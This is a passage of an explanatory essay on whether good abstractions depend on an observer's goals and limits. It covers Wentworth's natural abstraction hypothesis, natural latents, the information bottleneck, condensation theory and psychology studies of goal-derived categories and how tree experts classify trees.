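# Whether good abstractions depend on goals, questions and computational limits

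## What abstractions are and why minds might share them

An abstraction is a summary of a system that discards most of the detail and keeps what someone needs for some set of predictions or decisions. When a computer runs a program, for example, huge numbers of electrons drift through its chips, too many for anyone to track. An engineer can instead track the voltages at various points on a chip, which takes far fewer numbers and predicts the machine's behaviour almost as well. A programmer can ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as a logical circuit that handles ones and zeros. Each step loses information, but the loss barely affects predictions of what the program will output. Predicting how hot the chip will get would require some of the lost detail.

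People mostly agree on how to summarize the world. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), thinks that even very different minds would settle on roughly the same summaries if they studied the same world. Critics answer that how good a summary is depends on the observer, such as on its questions, goals, senses or computational limits.

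### Mutual information, sufficient statistics and latents

Mutual information is the number of bits an ideal reasoner learns about one variable by seeing another. Write H(X) for the reasoner's uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) for the uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. Then

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Wentworth uses a coin flip and a written record of it as a toy case in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. If the record is always right, seeing it removes the whole bit of uncertainty about a fair coin, so the mutual information is one bit. If the record is wrong a tenth of the time, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The definition of mutual information assumes a reasoner who has unlimited time and never makes a mistake, unlike any real mind.

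A sufficient statistic is a function of the data that predicts a chosen target as well as the full data does. For data Y, target X and function f, the condition is

P(X | Y) = P(X | f(Y)).

Suppose someone flips a bent coin a thousand times to estimate its probability of landing heads. The number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds no information about that probability. But if they want to know whether the first flip came up heads, the count is no longer enough. The data are the same in both cases, so which details can be safely discarded depends on what they want to know.

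A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly and that a model introduces to explain the observations. The coin's bias is a latent because people see only the flips. *Natural Latents: The Math* formally defines a latent Λ over observed variables X as just a conditional distribution, P(Λ | X), which is a rule for getting from the observations to the hidden quantity. In this picture, the world fixes the frequencies of X and each mind brings its own rule, so two people can agree completely on those frequencies and still explain them with different hidden quantities.

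### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth stated the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) as a bundle of three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold the information that matters "far away" from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
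- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

He treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions, and hopes to prove theorems about convergence. In one of his examples, an early scientist studies what determines the speed of a sled going down a hill. The scientist might suspect the slope, the sled's weight and material, the wetness of the snow, the phase of the moon, or a curse. In practice, perhaps a dozen variables out of billions are enough to get a repeatable speed. This is decent evidence that small, accurate summaries exist. It is much weaker evidence for convergence, because there could be more than one good summary, and rival scientific schools do sometimes describe the same phenomenon in different terms.

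Shared abstractions matter for alignment because human values concern trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever the quantum state of anything. If a capable AI system forms those concepts for itself, its designers can hope to refer to them when specifying what it should value. Otherwise, someone has to build a translation between the system's concepts and human ones.

Wentworth's favourite argument for expecting minds to share concepts is that babies learn words from very few examples. He gives it in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on an AI safety podcast. A baby who is shown an apple once or twice and hears the word "apple" more or less learns what the word means. A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for sorting them into apples and non-apples. Choosing among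 those rules by labelled examples alone would take something like 2^8,000,000 examples. Since babies need only one or two, they must already have sorted the world into a fairly short list of candidate things before they hear the word, and their parents' list must be nearly the same.

This seems a very strong argument that humans share a stock of concepts, but it gives less support to the wider hypothesis. Baby and parent share a world, but they also share a kind of brain, a kind of eye and a set of needs, and the argument does not show which of these explains their shared concepts. For that reason, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also cite apparent human concepts inside neural networks and signs that separately trained networks resemble one another internally. This evidence bears more directly on the wider hypothesis because networks do not share human biology, though people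 choose the networks' training data.

The phrase "a wide variety" is also somewhat vague. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth speaks of many kinds of agents "under selection pressure" and concedes that his mathematics does not yet address which agents those are. Until it does, a defender of the claim can always treat an awkward counterexample as an exception.

### What each objection would have to hit

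In 2023, reviewers of Wentworth's programme split the convergence claim into narrower ones. This is useful because an objection can refute one without refuting the others.

The mildest claim is that most minds learn subsets of a common stock of abstractions. One observer of a spinning gear may track its angle and speed, another its mass, and another its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. The claim allows people to have different concepts. A person who has never met snow lacks the concept, and an alien that watches Earth without caring about anything on its surface would presumably have no concept of a tree. Wentworth accepts both cases and says indifference has much the same effect as missing data. Evidence against the claim would have to be a successful observer whose concepts come from outside the common stock altogether.

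A bolder claim is that the stock of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. A mind could ignore the gear's rotation speed ω and temperature T taken separately and track only the product ω^α·T^β for some pair of exponents. Varying the exponents gives a continuous family of such summaries, each keeping slightly different information. If the stock is discrete, different minds do not settle on different members of a family like this. For example, a mind either uses the concept of a tree or does without it, and no other natural concept is arbitrarily close to it.

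Goals and limited memory are the most serious threat to the claim that abstractions form a discrete set. If a small shift in what an observer cares about, or in how many bits it can store, produces a small shift in its best summary, then the possible abstractions form a continuum. Two minds could then hold concepts that agree in ordinary cases but differ in strange ones. Wentworth answers with an analogy to clustering. Different algorithms will draw slightly different borders around six clumps of points, and a crude one may merge them into two or three, but there is no smooth range of answers in between. That is convincing for data that come in clumps. How much of the world is clumped in this way is an open empirical question, and the answer is probably different for trees than for justice.

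The final claim is that general-purpose minds can learn any abstraction in the shared stock. Someone who moves to a cold country learns "snow" from a few examples, and in principle a human could learn an AI system's concepts the same way. An observer's goals matter little, since they can change. Limits on sensing and computing matter a lot, because a mind cannot learn a variable that it can neither detect nor work out from what it does detect, however useful that variable would be. Even sympathetic accounts allow that a larger mind may track the world in more detail than a human brain can hold, so people may be unable to understand some of the concepts of a very capable AI system.

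### Natural latents and the turning gear

We need to define "roughly the same summary" exactly before anyone can check it. The current proposal, by Wentworth and David Lorell, is the natural latent, and the gear is a good example for introducing it.

If we measure the position and velocity of every atom in a small patch of the spinning gear, nearly all of what we record is heat, the random jostling of atoms. But averaging the atoms' velocities around the gear's centre mostly cancels the jostling and leaves an estimate of the rotation speed. Any other patch gives about the same estimate. Once we know the speed, the jostling in one patch doesn't help us predict the jostling in a patch far away. Wentworth's version uses patches of about a hundred atoms. The patches should be much bigger, because atoms in real metal at room temperature move at hundreds of metres per second, and a single snapshot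 of so few would give a poor estimate.

The two facts about the speed correspond to two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two distant patches and Λ a candidate latent. Mediation requires the patches to be independent given the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy requires that either patch alone be enough to recover the latent, at least approximately:

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0.

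A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The conditions rule out summaries that hold too much or too little. A full list of atomic positions and velocities in the first patch satisfies mediation trivially, because it contains everything the first patch could reveal. It fails redundancy, since nobody could reconstruct the list from the second patch. A single bit recording whether the gear turns clockwise can be read from either patch, so it satisfies redundancy, but it fails mediation because someone who knows only the direction can still learn from one patch how fast the other is moving. The gear's speed and direction together satisfy both conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes such a summary as capturing "all and only" what the patches share. Temperature is likewise a natural latent for well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium.

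What makes the definition attractive is uniqueness. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so minds that both find one have found the same thing under different names. (Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem stretches this to cases where only one of the two minds has a natural latent.)

Natural latents do not always exist, however. Wentworth and Lorell show that two variables have an exact one only when some function of the first always equals some function of the second, and the variables are independent given that shared value. Three flips of a coin of unknown bias do not have even an approximate natural latent. The flips are independent given the bias, but no single flip reveals it. No other latent works either, because one that could be recovered from any single flip would hold at most one bit, in effect the outcome of that flip, which the other two flips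 do not determine. If a thousand flips are split into two halves, the bias is an approximate natural latent, because each half gives a good estimate of it.

This fix depends on how the system is divided into parts. For the coin, the parts had to be batches of flips. For dogs, the parts cannot be individual animals, because any one dog may have three legs, so Wentworth and Lorell use large random sets of a thousand or ten thousand dogs. They expect many different ways of dividing up a system to produce approximately the same latent. That is plausible for gears and dogs, but it remains an expectation. The uniqueness result also assumes that the two minds already agree on the division, so it still depends on something about the observer, namely which parts they choose.

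### The objection, weak and strong

The general objection is that "good summary", like "to the left", is incomplete until we say what it is relative to. The formula for a sufficient statistic shows why, since removing the target leaves no condition for f to meet. Critics have identified several things about an observer that could supply what is missing, and a gear can illustrate each of them.

- Questions. An engineer who predicts the output shaft needs the gear's speed. One who predicts which tooth will crack needs the flaws in the metal.
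- Goals. A scrap dealer files the gear with old taps and copper wire, under things worth melting down.
- Sensors. An observer equipped only with a thermometer will have a concept of the gear's warmth and perhaps none of its rotation.
- Computation. If a sensor logs the speed in encrypted form, an ideal reasoner could extract it, and an observer without the key or the computing power gets nothing.
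- Level of detail. Tooth, gear, gearbox and car are all serviceable units.
- Choice of theory. One physicist describes the motion through forces, another through energies, and their predictions agree.

Everyday disagreement follows the same pattern. *Convergence of abstractions* notes that people share the concepts "cat" and "pain" but disagree over whether a given colour is blue or green, or how "freedom" applies to a case. The essay also points out that it is hard to tell whether such a difference comes from someone's error or from different goals.

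The title of another essay, *Abstractions are not Natural*, is the bluntest wording of the objection, but it could mean either of two theses. The weak thesis is that abstractions vary with the mind that forms them. The strong thesis is that the world does not constrain them, so every way of summarising a system suits some possible observer and nothing outside the observers favours one over another.

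The weak thesis is close to undeniable, and Wentworth does not deny it. In his view, values and experience affect which abstractions a mind picks from the available set, but not what the set contains. The strong thesis, taken without restriction, looks false. An observer who cares about one atom in one tooth of a gear has reason to record its position, but caring about the position does not make it predict anything about the far side of the gearbox. Wentworth argues in *Anatomy of a Gear* that, of all the atomic motion in a small chunk of one gear, only the average helps much in predicting the motion of a neighbouring gear, and this is true whatever the observer wants.

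A position between these two is harder to dismiss. The world may rule out almost every conceivable summary of it and still leave a great many, so that which one an observer uses depends only on its questions, senses and computational limits. If the remaining set is small and its members are clearly distinct, Wentworth's hypothesis holds more or less as he stated it. If the set is large, or its members differ only by degrees, two capable minds could each summarise the world accurately and still lack the concepts they would need to understand each other.

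## How questions and goals decide what a summary keeps

Wentworth's first formal definition of abstraction had the observer's questions built into it. In *What is Abstraction?* (2019), he starts from a detailed model L of some system and a query class Q, which is the set of questions a summary is required to answer. The smallest adequate summary stores the probability of each answer given the detailed state,

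P(Q | L),

and nothing more. If two detailed states give the same probabilities for every question in Q, the summary treats them as one state. For a box of gas near equilibrium, L covers every molecule, Q covers large-scale measurements such as pressure, and the summary comes down to temperature, volume and the number of molecules. For a street map of New York, Q includes the shortest route from Times Square to Central Park and leaves out the potholes.

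As the set of questions Q grows, the summary has to keep more. It can be empty if there are no questions, but to answer every possible question it has to keep every detail, and then it is no longer a summary.

### Any map is perfect for some questions

Wentworth immediately noticed that any map satisfies this definition if we let Q be the questions it happens to answer. A list of front-door colours on one street in Queens is then a perfect abstraction of New York City. The definition distinguishes good summaries from useless ones only if we restrict the questions.

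His first remedy was to look for large sets of questions that all need roughly the same information. The temperature, volume and molecule count of a gas predict any number of later measurements, and he takes this to be a fact about the gas. His later remedy uses distance to choose the questions. The gas example is hard to dispute, but "large" needs a way of counting. A three-bit summary can take eight values, so it determines the answers to exactly 2^8 = 256 different yes-or-no questions, whether the bits describe doors or temperature. For temperature to be the better summary, some questions must count for more than others.

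Satosi Watanabe derived a general result of this kind in 1969, the ugly duckling theorem. Suppose we have two swans and a duckling, and a property is any way of sorting the three birds into those that have it and those that lack it. There are eight such properties. Two birds agree on a property if both have it or both lack it. The two swans agree on four properties, and each swan agrees with the duckling on four. In general, n objects allow 2^n properties, and any two objects agree on half of them. If all properties count equally, the duckling is as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other. To conclude that the swans are more alike, we have to give "has a long neck" more weight than "is either the first swan or the duckling".

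The theorem shows that logic alone does not determine how to weight properties, but facts about the world might. An obvious proposal is to weight a property by how much else it predicts. If we know that a bird is a swan, for example, we can predict its size, voice and offspring. Wentworth's comparison of concepts to clumps of data points relies on something like this, and the clumps are real once someone has chosen the axes. But if we keep adding axes for arbitrary combinations of the original properties, the distances between the points eventually all become equal. A defender of the proposal therefore still needs a reason to include neck length and exclude the contrived properties.

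A commenter on Wentworth's 2019 post made the same point with goals. Suppose two friends want as many DNA strings as possible whose MD5 hash is a prime number. MD5 is a fixed procedure that scrambles any text into a number. The friends would want a word for such strings, and the commenter suggests "ana". The word would be useful to almost nobody else. Wentworth agreed, but thought this mattered less than it seems, because writing DNA as a string of four letters serves a very wide variety of goals and the hash serves few. He added that the shortest exact description of a thing doesn't depend on anyone's goals, and that summaries that leave out details will often reuse its methods. For example, someone who shortens a text file can keep an efficient code for its letters. That seems right, but an efficient code only helps with writing down the details one has decided to keep, not with choosing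 them.

### Choosing what the summary is about

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, turns the dependence on questions into a number. He first asks what someone who knows only the summary should believe about the full system, and answers with the distribution that is as spread out as the summary allows. Each question then gets two answers, one from the true system and one from this best guess. The gap D between them measures how far the summary "leaks", and the total loss is the average gap over the questions:

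loss = Σ p(Qᵢ) · D(true answer to Qᵢ, answer to Qᵢ from the summary).

The weights p(Qᵢ) do the job that Watanabe's theorem says something must do, and they come from whoever is asking.

One of Millidge's examples is the frictionless slope of school physics. For a block on a 30-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.05, the frictionless model gives an acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared. With friction, it is about 4.5, so the model is good enough for many questions about motion. But it is useless for calculating how much the block's underside warms up, because it predicts no warming at all. Millidge still expects some abstractions to serve many different questions, because processes with many random interactions tend to preserve a few kinds of information and destroy the rest.

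The best-known version of the idea is the information bottleneck. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, define the relevant information in a signal X as the information it provides about another signal Y. Their examples are the information that pictures of faces give about people's names and the information that speech sounds give about words. The method looks for a summary T, computed from X, that minimises

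I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y).

The first term penalizes information T keeps about X, and the second rewards information T gives about Y. β sets their relative weight, and so controls how much detail T keeps. Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains, so the bottleneck relaxes the sufficiency requirement and lets T keep only part of the information about Y.

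Suppose a recording contains one of eight words spoken by one of four people, with all 32 combinations equally likely. The recording then carries five bits that matter here, three for the word and two for the speaker. With β = 2, the objective comes out as follows (lower is better):

| What T keeps | Y is the word | Y is the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The speaker | 2 | −2 |
| The word | −3 | 3 |
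| Both | −1 | 1 |

Both columns use the same recordings and formula, but the best summary for one target is the worst for the other, and the two best summaries share no information.

The objective does not determine Y, so the user has to choose it. If we try to avoid the choice by using the recording itself as Y, every stored bit adds one unit of penalty and two of reward, so the best T keeps everything. An older approach, rate distortion theory, requires the user to specify how bad each kind of error is. The bottleneck replaces that specification with Y, which *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) calls the "relevance variable". Choosing Y still takes judgement, but it is more convenient than rating every kind of error. *The Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, by Strouse and Schwab, also starts from the premise that lossy compression involves deciding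 what is relevant.

A defender could take Y to be the system's own future. This target is much less arbitrary than the colours of doors, but it leaves the time horizon open. A summary of the atmosphere for predicting tomorrow's weather keeps the positions of storms. A summary for predicting the climate in 2100 can drop today's storms, but it needs the concentration of carbon dioxide.

### From predictions to decisions

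An agent with a goal needs to choose well, which may not require predicting much. Two situations that call for the same choice can often share a label. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, makes this idea exact. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ordered the main ways of merging an agent's states from the most cautious to the most aggressive. In their terms, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it.

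- Same model: merge two states if every action brings the same immediate reward and the same chances of ending up in each merged group.
- Same values under every policy: merge them if each action has the same value in both, however the agent behaves afterwards.
- Same optimal values: merge them if each action has the same value in both, provided that the agent behaves optimally afterwards.
- Same best action and best value: merge them if the best action is the same and is worth the same, and ignore how bad the other actions are.
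- Same best action: merge them if the best action is the same, whatever it is worth.

Suppose turning left is the best move at each of two road junctions and earns ten points at both. Turning right loses one point at the first junction and a hundred at the second. The third rule keeps the junctions apart, while the fourth merges them. If turning left were still the best move at both but earned ten points at one and fifty at the other, only the last rule would merge them.

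Li and his co-authors proved that an agent can plan with any of the first four kinds of summary and still find a policy that is optimal in the full environment. The last kind can mislead the agent, because merging states hides how much each one is worth and the agent may head for the wrong one. This limits how much an agent can discard if it is to keep learning and planning. But every rule for merging states depends on the rewards, even the most cautious one, so states that were safe to merge may no longer be if the rewards change.

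Christopher Grimm and colleagues applied similar reasoning in 2020 to agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Planning uses the model for one main calculation, repeated many times: given a policy and some estimate v of how good each state is, work out

expected reward now + γ · expected v(next state),

where γ is a discount on the future. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and estimates, if they give the same result for every pair in the set. The set plays the part of Q. A small set leaves many different models equally good, and an agent with limited capacity can pick the one that is easiest to learn. As the set grows, fewer models qualify, until only a complete description of the environment is left.

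DeepMind's program MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games using a model trained to predict rewards, values and moves. The training did not require the model to reconstruct the board or the screen. This is good evidence that a summary shaped by a goal can support very strong play. It is weaker evidence that such summaries are very different from ours, because a network trained this way can still represent the board.

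### Two goals on one board

Agents usually differ in more than their goals. A bee and a person, for example, also have different eyes and very different brains. Alfred Harwood devised a small game in which only the goals differ.

The board is a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, the game counts the points and resets the board to a random pattern. Player A earns a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Player B earns a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Both players have to use short programs, because a player with room for a lookup table of all 36 pixels would need no abstraction.

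Specifying the cursor's position exactly takes log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits. To know which colour a square should have, A needs only to know whether the cursor is in the top or the bottom half, which is 1 bit. B needs to know whether it is on the rim or in the inner square, which is 0.99 bits because the rim has 20 squares and the inner square has 16. The two divisions cross like this:

| | Inner square | Outer rim | Total |
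|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Bottom half | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Each half contains the same mixture of inner and outer squares, so knowing which half the cursor is in does not help predict whether it is on the rim. The mutual information between the two summaries is therefore zero. The players see the same board and have the same memory, but each discards everything the other keeps. Harwood suspects that trained systems would behave this way but reports no experiment, though players with so little memory seem to have no alternative.

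Wentworth could say that both divisions belong to the common stock of abstractions and that each player has learned part of it. But there are about 34 billion ways to split the game's 36 squares into two groups, and for each of them we can write a scoring rule that makes it the one a player needs to know. The common stock would then have to include every possible division, so it would not rule any out.

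A better defence of the hypothesis is that the board has no structure to abstract. Its starting pattern is random, so no pixel carries information about any other, while the hypothesis is about worlds whose parts do carry information about one another. Suppose the board always started as nine 2-by-2 blocks, each of a single colour. Both players could then record the starting pattern in nine bits instead of 36, and blocks would be useful to them whatever they earned points for. So the game shows that goals alone decide what a summary keeps when the world has no structure, but it doesn't show how much they decide when the world has plenty.

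One reply to Harwood puts both players on the same board. Player A now sees some of its pixels change back and has reason to ask which ones. The two players want opposite colours on the ten rim squares in the top half and the eight inner squares in the bottom half. To predict which of its pixels will keep their colour, A has to learn B's distinction between rim and inner squares. Likewise, if the friends with the prime hashes live among us and act on their goal, "ana" helps us predict what they will do.

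This works, given enough spare memory, but A learns a fact about B, and two minds that share a concept because one set out to study the other have not converged on it independently. Any goal would add its abstractions to the shared ones in this way as soon as someone pursued it, so which abstractions are natural would depend on who happens to be around. Harwood's own example is the dance honeybees use to tell other bees where the flowers are. People came to understand it only after years of study by researchers who wanted to know what the bees meant.

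Harwood also reports Alex Altair's suggestion that small changes to an agent's goal should change its abstractions very little, and that a large change in abstractions would require exponentially different goals. This remains a conjecture because nobody has yet defined the distance between goals or the distance between abstractions.

The pixel game gives a rough idea of what to expect. We can turn A's scoring rule into B's by reversing the preferred colour of one square at a time, which takes 18 steps. After k steps, the top-and-bottom division gets k squares wrong and the rim-and-inner division gets 18 − k wrong. A player with room for only one of these simple divisions should therefore keep the top-and-bottom division for eight steps, be indifferent at the ninth, and switch at the tenth. Small changes do leave the abstraction unchanged, as Altair expects, but this stability comes from the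 player's small memory, and the switch takes ten changed squares, which is not an exponential number.

### Condensation and the questions two minds must share

The bottleneck measures how much information a summary keeps about a target, but it doesn't specify how to divide that information into separate concepts. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) also points out this limit of information theory. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is an attempt to address it by scoring a set of concepts on how easily they can be used to answer questions.

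Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. The clerk must be able to answer a fixed list of questions and has a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text in total as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, it is better to put the equations in a separate notebook with both tags. Otherwise, the clerk has to fetch the same equations twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

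In the formal version, the questions are "given variables" X₁, …, Xₙ, and the notebooks are latents. Each latent Y(B) belongs to a set B of given variables that it helps to answer, and anyone who has all the latents relevant to a variable must be able to reconstruct that variable. For a set A of variables that someone asks about,

score(A) = the sum of H(Y(B) | every Y(C) whose set C strictly contains B), over all B that overlap A.

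The score cannot fall below H(X(A)), the uncertainty about the answers. Condensation is perfect when the score reaches this minimum for every possible A at once.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works through a small case. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from a pair, cat or dog for animals and hammer or saw for tools. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. Suppose we store the words whole, or store the topic once and tag it with all three words, or tag it by mistake with only the second and third. The number of bits fetched is then:

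| Question about | Minimum | Words stored whole | Topic tagged with all three | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the natural arrangement reaches the minimum every time, so the list of questions determines both which concept to form and what that concept is about.

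The main result is that if two people each find a perfect condensation of the same variables, then for any set A, the latents tagged with A or with any set containing A carry the same information in both systems. Each person can therefore compute the other's from their own. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation*, show that the uniqueness of natural latents is the special case in which all the variables share a single latent. They also show that perfection requires something like the redundancy condition to hold between each latent and the variables in its set. The example above meets this condition because any one of the three words reveals the topic.

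Eisenstat has an approximate theorem for imperfect cases. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he describes conditions under which two systems of concepts should match one to one. Under weaker conditions, a small group of one person's latents determines each of the other's latents. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that a score close to the minimum guarantees the two main conditions. The worked examples are still rather artificial. Eisenstat's example uses sums of rolls of biased dice, and he would like better ones.

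When condensation is perfect, the same arrangement is best for every visitor, so it does not matter how often each question comes up. This is an advance on Millidge's weighted average. Two observers who ask the same questions at very different frequencies because their goals differ should still end up with the same concepts.

However, perfect condensation is not always possible. Take two independent fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, and any two determine the third, so together they contain only two bits. If we store each variable separately, every question about one or two of them requires the minimum number of bits, but a question about all three requires fetching three bits instead of two. If we store only the two flips and tag both of them for the third variable, a question about all three requires only two bits,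 but a question about just the match also requires two, even though its answer is one bit. No arrangement achieves the minimum for every question, so the better choice again depends on how often each question is asked.

The list of questions matters even when condensation is perfect. Demski stresses in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) that the agreement theorem assumes a correspondence between the two agents' given variables. The agents can disagree about the values of these variables, but they must agree that the variables exist. The two players in Harwood's game lack this correspondence, since A is asked which half the cursor is in and B is asked whether it is on the rim, so the theorem does not apply to them. Even a third player who had to answer both questions would keep them in two separate notebooks, because there is no shared information to put in a third notebook.

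According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and would rather describe what minds have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski comments that the mathematics doesn't reflect this view, because under its conditions there is a correct set of latents. Both descriptions seem fair, since the theory gives one right answer for each list of given variables but doesn't determine which variables belong on the list.

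Kirchner faced this choice when he extracted features from small language models, including GPT-2 small, and used a version of the condensation score to test whether they captured anything shared between words. He used the word positions in a short stretch of text as the given variables. On the openings of children's stories, the best features saved bits by capturing patterns such as "once upon a time there was a". On random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner thinks word positions were the wrong variables for web text, and that grammatical units such as phrases might work better. He has not yet tested whether two separately trained systems would agree on their concepts, which is what the theorem is about.

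## Categories people build around their purposes

Psychologists have measured how people's categories change with their goals. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, used "ad hoc" for categories that people make up to reach a goal, such as things to take from one's home during a fire. That category includes children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. A common category like "bird" follows correlations in the world, since an animal with feathers probably also flies and builds nests. The fire category cuts across these correlations by grouping the dog with the stereo, even though the dog has far more in common with a cow.

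### How solid a made-up category is

Some members of a common category are better examples of it than others, a difference psychologists call typicality. Most people think a chair is a better example of furniture than a bookcase, and they disagree about whether a radio counts. Barsalou suspected that ad hoc categories might lack typicality, with every member as good an example as any other.

He gave twelve students eight categories, including "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and "things that could fall on your head". For each one, the students picked out the members from six items and ranked all six from best to worst example. Their rankings agreed closely (0.87 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect), and a few items split them just as "radio" does for furniture. Later experiments compared ad hoc categories with common ones such as fruit and birds:

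| | Common | Ad hoc | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters on typicality | 0.50 | 0.56 | |
| Different examples that 20 people produced, per category | 20.3 | 37.0 | |
| Share of 48 studied words recalled | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| Word groups remembered at all, out of 12 | 9.42 | 7.33 | 7.33 |

The last two rows come from a memory test. Students studied twelve groups of four words, and each group had a common label, an ad hoc label or no label. Once a student had remembered one word from a group, an ad hoc label helped a little in recalling the others, but students remembered at least one word from those groups no more often than from groups of unrelated words. So people grade the members of a made-up category as consistently as they grade the members of a category like fruit, even though the made-up category is barely established in memory.

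Goals also affect whether people notice such a category. Barsalou showed students four members of an ad hoc category and asked what they had in common. The students found the task fairly hard, and agreement between their answers was only 0.59. Agreement was 0.90 among students who had first read a short story about someone with a relevant goal. The story made no such improvement for fruit or birds. This result is mixed evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the category people see in the same four items depends on their goal, but people who share a goal see nearly the same one.

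However, all of these people were American undergraduates, who share much more than a goal. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran warn that findings from such standard samples often fail to hold in other populations.

### Ideals and averages

Barsalou asked in 1985 what makes an item a good example of its category. In common categories, the main factor was how much the item resembled the other members. In goal-derived categories, which include ad hoc categories that have become familiar, resemblance played no part, and the best examples were those closest to an ideal. A down jacket is the best example of clothes to wear in the snow because it is the warmest, although it is not much like boots or gloves. Among foods to avoid on a diet, those with more calories are better examples.

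Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, found that goals help shape even common categories for people who know a subject well. They asked 24 tree experts from the Chicago area and 20 students to rate how good an example of "tree" each of 48 local species was. The students' ratings depended almost entirely on familiarity. They rated the Amur maple highest, though few had heard of it, presumably because it is called a maple.

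The experts rated the tallest trees as the best examples of trees and "weed trees" as the worst. Weed trees grow where nobody wants them, drop branches and clog gutters. With other factors held constant, typicality correlated 0.54 with height, −0.59 with weediness and 0.35 with resemblance to other trees. Lynch and her co-authors thought of height only after looking at the pattern, so that result needs testing on a new sample. They could not name any goal that height serves, and suggested that it may matter because it separates trees from shrubs. An ideal therefore does not have to come from a purpose, though weediness clearly does.

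A purpose can make a large difference even between two maples. The experts ranked the sugar maple second of the 48 species and the box elder 45th. They had put the box elder in a group of weed trees 13 times and the sugar maple never. Scott Atran found something similar among the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala. They named the wild turkey as a "true" bird because it is beautiful and good to eat, whereas Michigan students chose small perching birds. In both cases people disagree about which members are best, but there is no sign that they disagree about what is a tree or a bird.

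Purposes seem to have much less effect on where people draw a category's border. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of classification context on categorization in natural categories*, asked people to classify borderline members of eight common categories for a practical purpose, a technical purpose or no particular purpose. The purpose generally made no difference to their answers.

### Three kinds of expert and the same trees

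The 24 experts were taxonomists, who do research and teaching; landscapers, who choose trees to suit a site; and park maintenance workers, who plant, prune and remove them. In 1997, Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran gave each expert cards naming the 48 species and asked them to "put together the trees that go together by nature". The experts then merged their piles into larger groups and split them into smaller ones, which produced a hierarchy of species for each person. The number of steps between two species in the hierarchy measured how similar that person thought they were.

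People in all three occupations sorted trees into mostly biological groups. The taxonomists' arrangement correlated 0.97 with scientific classification and included no groups based on goals. The maintenance workers added a group for weed trees. The landscapers departed furthest from biology and also had groups for street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees.

Landscapers sorted trees by use, but when Medin and his colleagues asked them to guess which trees share an unknown biological property, they reasoned from biological relatedness. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999), in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize*, conclude that landscapers have both ways of grouping trees and use whichever suits the task. They expect landscapers to group trees by use when asked a different question, such as which trees would shade a particular house.

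The maintenance workers differed in the opposite way, sorting much as science does but reasoning differently about disease. Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Expertise and category-based induction*, asked the experts which of two new diseases would affect "more other kinds of trees". In one item, the first disease strikes the white pine and the weeping willow, and the second strikes two species of birch. Pines and willows are distant relatives, so a disease that attacks both can probably attack many trees, and on that reasoning the first disease is the better answer. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, report how often each group chose the more varied pair:

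| | Taxonomists | Landscapers | Maintenance workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more varied pair | 86% | 71% | 27% |
| Typicality and height | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Typicality and weediness | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Typicality and resemblance to other trees | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

(The lower rows give the correlations Lynch and her co-authors found, with other factors held constant.)

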